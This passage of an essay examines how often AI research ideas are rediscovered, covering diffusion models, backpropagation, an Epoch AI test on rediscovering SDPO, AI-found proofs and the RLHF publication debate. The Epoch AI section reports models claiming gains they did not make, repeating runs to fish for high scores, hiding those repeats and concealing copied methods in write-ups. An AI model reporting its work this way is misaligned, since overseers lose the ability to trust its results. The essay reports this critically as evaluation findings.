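Suppose σ is 0.1 and the noise moves a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6. The target is −0.1/0.01 = −10, and the minus sign means the pixel should go back down. Because the target is the noise multiplied by a fixed number, learning the score amounts to learning to remove noise.

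Song and Ermon had their own reason for adding noise of several sizes, which was to fill gaps in the training data. Realistic pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, so a network has almost no data elsewhere from which to learn a direction. Their program starts with the largest noise and works down, which is very close to running a diffusion model in reverse.

There is good evidence that Song and Ermon developed their method independently. Song told Quanta that he had not known about diffusion models, and that Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after the paper came out to point out the connection. Song was a student at Stanford, where Sohl-Dickstein had developed the 2015 method, and his paper with Ermon even mentions minimum probability flow, an earlier technique of Sohl-Dickstein's. That a specialist so close to the work had missed the 2015 paper suggests that it was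 not widely known.

### What changed in 2020

Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel combined the two lines of work in 2020. They kept the step-by-step construction from 2015, but used a more modern network and trained it to predict the noise, as Song and Ermon had in effect done. Blopig's *A timeline of sampling methods of diffusion models* credits them with a simpler recipe that trained reliably.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Song and Ermon had reached a Fréchet inception distance of 25.32, and Ho and colleagues lowered it to 3.17. The main obstacle had been the quality of the pictures, not a lack of data, since Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had used CIFAR-10 too. Ho told Quanta that he needed "great-looking samples" to get other researchers' attention. Sampling was still slow, but good pictures gave many people a reason to work on the speed. By 2022, DALL·E 2, Stable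 Diffusion and Imagen, the best-known text-to-image systems, all used versions of the method.

Researchers now see these approaches as closely related. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents diffusion, score-based models and flow matching as one method with different prediction targets.

Without the 2015 paper, Song and Ermon would still have published in 2019, but Ho, who built directly on the 2015 construction, might have taken longer. Song and Ermon posted an improved version of their own method in June 2020, the same month as Ho's paper, so someone would probably have produced convincing pictures within a year or so.

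### Finding an idea and showing that it works

Hinton and Ho are famous largely for showing that backpropagation and diffusion models, respectively, worked well enough for others to adopt. That is a separate achievement from finding the ideas, which Linnainmaa, Werbos and Sohl-Dickstein had done earlier. Chain-of-thought prompting has a similar history. AI Dungeon players found it first, but research papers did not credit them.

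The longer an idea goes unused, the easier it is to replace the person who found it. Suppose independent groups find an idea every five years on average. If a convincing demonstration comes 15 years after the first discovery, the chance that nobody else would have found the idea by then is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. If the demonstration comes after six months, the chance is about 90 percent. A long wait for adoption makes a discoverer look far ahead of the field, but it also gives other people time to make the same discovery. This argument is weaker if the wait is a sign that almost nobody was looking.

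We can infer much less from the repeated discoveries about whether the demonstrations were replaceable. Several people discovered backpropagation while working alone, but Werbos was unable for a decade to get others to use it. A good demonstration needs an example that sceptics care about, and somebody willing to keep working on a method that looks worse than its rivals. Hinton had both the skills and the method, but he put backpropagation aside for more than a year.

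On the other hand, anyone who hears about an idea can try to demonstrate it, but discovering it requires thinking of it. Terrence Sejnowski, who had worked with Hinton on Boltzmann machines, learned about backpropagation from Rumelhart in 1983. He tried it immediately, found it about ten times as fast as Boltzmann machines, and later used it to train NETtalk. Demonstrations also become easier as computers and networks improve. On balance, the demonstrations seem to have been harder to replace than the discoveries. Without the 1986 paper, the field might have been delayed by a few years, and without Ho's, probably by months. Both figures are guesses, because the histories contain no second demonstration that was independent of the first.

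### Discoveries that nobody else was close to making

Some researchers who want their work to make a difference argue that they should study singletons instead of multiples. In online discussions, they have tried to list discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information is a popular candidate, because the closest earlier work was about 20 years old and lacked its central theorems. General relativity is another. Einstein thought that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905, but the idea of gravity as curved spacetime was much further from what other physicists were doing. David Hilbert worked on the final equations at the same time as Einstein, but he started from Einstein's earlier papers, so his work is closer to an extension of Einstein's than to an independent discovery.

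Famous examples like these are weak evidence, because publication would have stopped any rivals. Neglected discoveries, like Cavendish's unpublished findings, are better evidence. But one participant in the discussion pointed out that a discovery as neglected as Mendel's may also have changed little.

This reply seems right about Mendel, but it doesn't apply to every neglected discovery. The mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his main manuscripts appeared only in 1846. Apparently nobody had reached his central insights in the meantime, and mathematicians then built the theory of groups partly on them. The reply's strength depends on whether the people who finally used an idea got it from the neglected work or found it themselves. Linnainmaa's thesis resembles Mendel's paper in this respect. The 2015 diffusion paper is an intermediate case, because Song did not need it but Ho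 used it.

Another participant argued that small accelerations matter because, if important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. This is true only if the later discoveries were held up by the lack of that one. Finding backpropagation in 1970 brought very little forward, because neural-network researchers did not know about it.

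### Do ideas wait for hardware?

Slow computers are another possible reason for the delays. In a 1991 interview, Minsky said that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for it. But Werbos was using it on real data by 1974, and Hinton first tested it in the 1980s on a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. Better hardware made the method more useful, but early researchers could have run a small demonstration on the computers they had.

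Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how much computation better algorithms save in training language models, and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

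They extended these trends to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7, and the other improvements they counted contribute 2.6 combined. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be measured using logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total.

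An idea like this can look unimpressive when somebody first tries it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may make small models worse and large ones better. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found hints of this in experiments with two sizes of a small language model. The methods they expected to depend on scale hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. This trend is consistent with the suggestion, but the methods did not clearly improve the larger model.

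The 3,360 figure is also uncertain. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that criticizes the estimate for extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond small experiments. The essay also argues that much of the progress may have come from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

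Other evidence suggests that researchers seldom need much hardware to find an idea. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers who introduced the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics processors. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later, larger tests.

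These results help with a disagreement about how much computation the largest advances need. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of Sanderson's team wrote that such advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A commenter on a forum copy of the article replied that the three largest had all started at tiny scale. Both can be partly right, because an idea found with little computation may still need a lot to validate. A researcher without much hardware could then be first to an idea but unable to show how good it is.

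If most of the gains came from a few ideas, average rates of rediscovery are also a poor guide to what the field would have lost without the original discoverers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how one algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can look like a steady stream of new algorithms. Dozens of small improvements could each have been rediscovered within months, while the pace of progress depended mainly on how long someone else would have taken to invent the transformer.

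*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which researchers found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. Ideas that work best on small computers could then have gone unnoticed because the best-funded groups had little use for them.

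## Whether AI systems rediscover research ideas

Researchers can test whether a language model rediscovers an idea by choosing one that appeared after the model's training data end and keeping it from the model. Historians have no equivalent test, since they can't remove Hinton from the 1980s and see how long backpropagation would have taken to catch on. Epoch AI published the results of such a test on language models in October 2026. The models did not come close to matching the hidden method, although two groups of people had published versions of it within days of each other.

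### The hidden method

The method was self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It trains language models on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. GRPO, a common method for such tasks, has the model try each problem several times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, even if a single wrong character made the program fail. If all the attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

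SDPO also uses feedback that explains a failure. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes one. The user then says the list shouldn't include *n*. The same model recalculates the probability of each token in its first answer, this time with the user's remark in its input. If the probability of a token that wrongly adds *n* to the list falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.3, its score is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. Tokens whose probability hasn't changed score zero. Training then moves the model's original probabilities towards the ones it calculated with the remark.

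On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8 percent accuracy with SDPO and 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO.

Siyan Zhao and colleagues published a method closely related to SDPO in the same month, January 2026. In their method, the informed copy of the model sees a correct solution instead of an error message. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, report that the two groups worked independently. Hübotter and colleagues list another concurrent paper, by Idan Shenfeld and others, but Shenfeld also co-wrote the SDPO paper, so this one is not an independent discovery. As with DPO, the underlying ideas were older. Snell and colleagues had proposed a form of self-distillation in 2022, and other researchers had since trained models on their own output with a larger model as teacher.

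### Epoch AI's test

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, enough for roughly 125 runs of the size that Hübotter and colleagues used in some of their tests. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Neither had seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI blocked their internet access.

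While Epoch AI was preparing its results, the two companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. Epoch AI tested these too, and in a separate run gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | Knowledge of the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement, although it claimed one |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | The best score of any model, but lower than the paper's |
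| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5, with the paper | Full text | Still lower than the paper's score |

Sol's method made training much slower, so Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. Without that adjustment, Sol's share would be 35 percent. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying methods it had already learned. For a sense of scale, 15 percent of the 7.6-point gain that Hübotter and colleagues reported on programming problems would be 1.1 points.

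Luck can easily produce a gain of that size. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a high score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will on average score 1.2 points above the mean, even if the method hasn't improved. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI excluded the gains from these repeats.

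The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial copy of SDPO and searched the starting code for "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention SDPO. Someone who read only the write-up might have counted the method as an independent rediscovery. To rule out this mistake, investigators need the full record of an AI system's work and a good idea of what was in its training data.

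### What the result says about human researchers

Although the models failed to find SDPO, human researchers would probably have found at least the general idea soon without Hübotter and colleagues, since Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same method within days. The use of error messages might have taken longer to find.

A single failed attempt is also weak evidence that a whole field would fail. Suppose a hundred groups work on a problem independently, and each has a 1 percent chance of solving it in a given month. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed that month. Two AI systems with fixed budgets can therefore both fail at something that the field would find almost immediately. Success would have been much more informative, because if a model could match SDPO for a few thousand dollars without having seen it, many other people could presumably have done so too.

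It is also unclear whether the models failed to think of the idea or failed to make it work. Fable 5.1 probably knew about SDPO and still abandoned it when its experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper. So either model could have thought of the idea in the blind test and dropped it after a faulty implementation. Epoch AI could check by searching the transcripts for anything resembling SDPO. If the models often proposed it and then gave it up, that would be evidence that the idea was easy to find but hard to demonstrate, as backpropagation seems to have been.

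Epoch AI tested whether the models could match SDPO's improvement, and any new method that did so would have counted. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much performance the field would have lost without SDPO, but it does not directly test whether someone would have found SDPO itself.

### Searching for better training methods

People had already used language models to look for new training methods. In the DiscoPOP project, described in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a model write new preference losses as code. According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), the team kept the framework of Tang and colleagues, in which several methods apply different functions to the same margin, and asked the model for alternatives to DPO's function. The proposals included a "Combined Exponential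 + Logistic Loss" and a "Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss". Judging by these names, the model was mostly combining and adjusting familiar functions.

DiscoPOP can't show whether a language model would have rediscovered DPO, because Lu and colleagues gave the model the margin from DPO's derivation, so the losses it found build on DPO. A better test would take a model trained only on text from before 2023, give it the goal of RLHF, and ask it how to reach that goal without reinforcement learning. DPO's derivation takes a few lines of algebra and no experiments, so a failure on this test would be much easier to interpret than the failure to match SDPO.

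More recent evidence suggests that models can be very good at designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on these parts of research, using eight new problems of the kind that AI developers work on. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

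Sherburn's result is consistent with Epoch AI's, because Sherburn set the problems and removed programming from the comparison, and Epoch AI didn't test Opus 5.5. Together, the two results suggest that the models mainly struggle to choose a promising direction and make it work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similarly negative conclusion about whole projects from two case studies, and argues that the usual tests cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

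### Two proofs three hours apart

AI systems have been much more successful in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and in 2026 they produced several results twice. None of the examples below comes from deep learning, and they probably overstate how easily AI systems could replace a deep-learning researcher today, because a computer can definitively check a formal proof, whereas testing a new training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results.

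In July 2026, two groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography to arXiv about three hours apart. Hall reports this in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, an article for Scientific American. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which aims to encrypt a message so that a thief can't split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. It uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern version of the problem in 2019. Earlier solutions were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions, and the new proofs removed both limitations.

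Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one of the papers. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at different University of California campuses, wrote the other. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard a speaker raise the problem at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month, and each then gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, OpenAI's newly released version of Sol that coordinates several agents. Both papers credit the model with the central ideas.

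The groups apparently learned of each other's work only on the day they submitted. Ragavan had sent the proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, who was also one of Ananth's students and heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth.

If efficient proofs appeared at a constant rate of one every seven years, the chance of a second within three hours of the first would be about 1 in 20,000. The talk and the new model clearly triggered both proofs. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, which also suggests that the model made the difference.

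When two people solve a problem by their own efforts, each success is evidence that people with their training can solve it. If both used the same model, much of their success comes from the model's ability, so the two results are weaker evidence that many researchers were about to find the proof for themselves. But they are stronger evidence that someone else with the model could have found it, because the model succeeded twice under different conditions. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA to help models develop and criticise possible solutions.

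Nobody knows how many other people gave the model the same problem and got nothing useful. If 20 people tried and only these two attempts worked, the success rate would be about 10 percent. At that rate, if 50 more people each tried once, there would be a 99.5 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Ananth says that when somebody mentions an open problem, people now start by checking whether GPT can solve it. If this habit is common, someone would probably have found a proof soon even without either group.

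People still had to choose the problem and know enough cryptography to check and rewrite the model's answer. Ragavan had to reorganise a rough draft, and Ananth and Sahai refined and verified their proof. If proofs become easy to find, people who pose good questions may become harder to replace than those who answer them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next example involves two models from rival companies. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* > 0. Computer scientists relied on this assumption to show that many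 other problems were hard.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates the discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October. An internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens and found the algorithm without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's result also came from an internal model, and Samoilova (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, links to a manuscript dated 25 October.

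The two results match closely. Both algorithms beat the exponential bound and also solve the harder problem of counting all the combinations that satisfy the conditions. Both companies also published versions in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though for a somewhat weaker bound. Neither algorithm is useful in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only above 10^10000 variables.

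Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent, and there is no public evidence against this. But the date of OpenAI's manuscript doesn't show when its model found the proof, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the gap between the discoveries. The identical announcement dates don't show the gap either, because a company that hears about a rival's result can bring its own announcement forward. Just hearing that someone had refuted the hypothesis would also have helped a rival, who would then have known to look for a fast algorithm instead of a proof that none exists. Nothing suggests that this happened here.

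The companies did have access to the same published research. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski showing that two other conjectures in the field could not both be true. A reference list doesn't show what the model used, but recent human research may have made the discovery easier for both models.

If the discoveries were independent, the refutation would have come at most days or weeks later without one of the companies. Compared with the cryptography proofs, this is better evidence that the result did not depend on one particular model. But both models were internal, so few people outside the two companies could have repeated the work. If neither company had done it, the hypothesis might have stood until somebody else had an equally capable model. It might have stood much longer if the work had been left to people, who had not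 refuted it in 27 years.

### Navier–Stokes and a rival's tools

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

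The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster said that they had solved the corresponding problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In a statement reported by Scientific American, he said that they had made significant progress towards Navier–Stokes in August, and that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, notes that the complaint came with a hastily published version of the pair's results, so the one-day gap is weak evidence of when either side made its discovery.

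OpenAI agrees that there were rumours but describes them differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI says researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and on 1 September they began using their new model to try to solve the remaining ones. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's unpublished work.

The dispute is also about Buckmaster's use of OpenAI's coding tool. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to know what data the model was trained on, who at OpenAI could read the prompts, and what instructions the agents received.

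The approach that OpenAI's model used, called forcing, came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Both sides could have started from the mathematicians' work, so a similar method would not prove copying.

The timing looks worse for OpenAI, because the company says a rumour led to the project. Even if the rumour contained no mathematics, it may have persuaded OpenAI that an attempt was worth millions of dollars. So the date of OpenAI's proof is poor evidence of when it would have solved the problem without hearing about anyone else's work. The 88 hours are better evidence that it could have solved the problem quickly once it decided to try, provided the agents had no help from the pair's method.

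On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The proof makes it plausible that the pair would soon have solved the prize problem by themselves, but by then they had OpenAI's result to learn from and a strong reason to hurry.

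Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen questioned the company's account of an AI discovery in biology. The scientist's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The match doesn't prove that the team's research reached the system that made the finding. But researchers who use a company's model to develop an unpublished idea may later have to rely on the company's records to show whether the company made the same discovery independently.

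## What a short delay means for safety researchers who publish

If someone else would have published a method a few months later, a safety researcher may conclude that publishing it first does no harm, even if the method also makes AI systems more capable. Researchers argued about this in early 2023. Their main example was RLHF, the method of training on human preferences that DPO later simplified.

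### The dispute over human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to stronger safety methods. After ChatGPT's success, critics complained that the work had mostly made AI more profitable. Christiano replied in a January 2023 essay that RLHF still mattered little to companies' revenues, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". He expected safety research in general to add little to capabilities, since safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

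Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. In return, researchers could study how a basic method fails and build on it. One proposal that uses the same components has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, objected that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also denied that RLHF was overdetermined, saying that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his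 point. However, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, about two months before ChatGPT came out.

Christiano replied that RLHF had improved OpenAI's models only modestly. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was conversational and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. People would have noticed with a later release anyway, so he wanted to know how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

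Habryka and Christiano were closer than they had seemed once they used numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. All these figures are guesses, but the two men's estimates differ by weeks or months.

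The number of DPO-like methods that appeared in spring 2023 supports Christiano's claim that many people would have looked for something like RLHF by then. It is weak evidence about whether they would have done so between 2020 and 2022, because ChatGPT had helped attract researchers to the topic.

### The same discount for benefits and harms

Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," and added that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. On this view, the work being replaceable reduces the harm from RLHF but does not excuse it, so the harm still has to be measured and compared with the good it did.

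A short delay reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the harm. If a method would have appeared four months later anyway, publishing it now brings forward both its safety benefits and its contribution to capabilities by four months. This lowers the stakes of the decision, but it can't by itself turn a harmful publication into a good one. Habryka made a similar complaint about people working on RLHF. He recalled them telling him that the work might well not happen without them, so they could not then call it inevitable when asked about the harm.

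Christiano argued that his team's early work on RLHF could have given safety researchers a head start of years while speeding up AI products by only months. The team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and others would have done so once it was. This argument is coherent, but it requires that other companies would have caught up by about 2022, which Habryka doubted.

### Conjecture's reply

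Conjecture, the safety company that also disagreed with Christiano about chain-of-thought prompting, published a more general reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, on 15 February 2023. It argued that research is not an efficient market in which somebody immediately takes every opportunity. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may therefore not occur to the others.

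DPO and speculative decoding support this argument, since both appeared years after their ingredients were available. But the pressure that Conjecture found missing arrived with ChatGPT, so the argument fits early RLHF better than a method that dozens of companies now want.

Conjecture also objected that progress is roughly exponential at first, so a small early gain becomes a large one later and could bring catastrophe much closer. It added that if every safety researcher dismissed their own small acceleration as unimportant, the accelerations would add up.

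### How much time a small gain saves

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph removed between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe. He then questioned the claim about compounding. Exponential growth means that capability *C* follows

dC/dt = kC

where *k* is a constant. An early gain does get bigger under this equation, but the time it saves stays the same. In Shah's first wording, preserved in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, "Exponentials are memoryless." To find out how much sooner a milestone arrives, it is enough to ask how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

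Suppose capability doubles every year and a new method gives it a one-time increase of 5 percent. The method saves ln(1.05)/ln(2) = 0.07 years, or about 26 days. If a dangerous level is 16 times today's, the field would reach it in four years without the method and about 26 days sooner with it. The method raises capability from 1 to 1.05 today, and from 16 to 16.8 after four years, so the gap in capability grows from 0.05 to 0.8 while the time saved stays the same. The dangerous level would arrive on the same date if the 5 percent increase came in the third year instead.

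Conjecture answered with an example about money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment now, and that sum grows at 20 percent a year, it becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same $2 billion whenever it came. Early gains save more time in the example mainly because of this assumption, since a fixed sum is a larger share of a smaller field. If the field invests $40 billion today, an extra $2 billion adds 5 percent and saves 98 days at that growth rate. Ten years later the field invests $248 billion, and $2 billion saves only 16 days.

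The 26-day estimate also depends on nobody else finding the method. If another group would have found it four months later, the field would have had the same 5 percent from then on either way, and in the simplest model any later milestone would arrive on the same day. Getting one idea four months sooner is therefore very different from getting dangerous AI four months sooner.

Some of the lead could last if the other group no longer had to do the same work and found something else instead. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a commenter from AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, described preliminary data on this. If progress followed an underlying trend, it would usually slow after a large advance. In the data, which covered AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress, which suggests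 that leads tend to last. The dataset was small, and AI Impacts had not done rigorous statistics.

### When early gains do compound

Shah's result depends on *k* staying constant. If impressive systems attract more investment, or if AI systems do more of the research, *k* rises with capability. A commenter at OpenAI agreed with Shah about exponentials but suggested that Conjecture could be right under hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

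The difference is large. Suppose a dangerous level is 1,024 times today's and the field would reach it in ten years under each of three growth rules, with *k* chosen to fit. A permanent 5 percent jump that nobody else would have made saves:

| Growth rule | Jump now | Jump after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| dC/dt = k√C (percentage growth slows) | 3 days | 84 days |
| dC/dt = kC (percentage growth is constant) | 26 days | 26 days |
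| dC/dt = kC² (percentage growth speeds up) | 174 days | 18 days |

Conjecture's claim about early gains is right in only the bottom of the three rows. Even there, the time saved depends heavily on whether the jump was replaceable. If somebody else would have made the same jump four months later, making it now saves about six days instead of 174. The six days remain because capability grew slightly faster during those four months.

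*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to take the bottom row seriously. It warns that automating AI research could speed up capabilities more than safety, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and the forecasters gave 8 percent. When told to assume that AI systems could beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5 percent and the forecasters gave 18 percent.

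Christiano's view was closer to the top row. He thought making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 might bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because building chips, training people and developing products all take time. Holding back a method could also create an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people have got them to do, which somebody would later close abruptly. If time near the end is twice as valuable for safety research as time now, losing a year now and regaining half a year near the end breaks even. Christiano still believed faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance.

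This argument depends on progress slowing down later. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if progress doesn't slow and developers replace their systems twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each one, so they make less progress at every level of capability.

### Replaceable one at a time

Conjecture's point that small accelerations add up is strongest when several groups have the same idea. Suppose team A posts an idea in January and team B independently posts it in February, and that if neither had posted it, the field would have got it two years later than it did. If only A had stayed silent, the idea would have arrived a month later, and if only B had, it would have arrived at the same time. Each team can therefore truthfully call itself replaceable, even though together they brought the idea forward by two years.

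The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to divide the 24 months. It adds the teams one at a time and credits each with the difference it makes on joining. If A joins first, A gets 24 months and B gets none. If B joins first, B gets 23 and A gets one. Averaging the two orders gives A 12.5 months and B 11.5, which add up to the full 24.

That is a reasonable way to share credit or blame, but it doesn't measure what A's silence would achieve. If B will publish regardless, A can delay the idea by only a month. A's choice matters more if B is likely to follow it, perhaps because the teams have an agreement or accept the same norm. If B has a chance *q* of holding back when A does, A's silence delays the idea by 1 + 23*q* months on average. That is 3.3 months when *q* is 10 percent and 12.5 months when it is 50 percent.

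The argument that small speedups add up to a large one is weaker when researchers have different ideas. If a hundred researchers each bring AI forward by one day, the total is about a hundred days, but each researcher has already counted the harm from one of them. As long as each day does about the same harm and each researcher's work is worth more than that harm, the hundred projects together are worthwhile too. The accounting fails when researchers each leave out an effect because someone else would have caused it, so nobody counts it.

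Agreements to hold back research are fragile because one group can advance capabilities without asking the others. If ten groups have an idea and each has a 10 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will publish is 65 percent. If one group promises not to publish, that chance falls only to 61 percent.

AI companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces a statement backed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. They say that society may need the option of gaining more time as companies automate AI research, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

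### The size of the safety field

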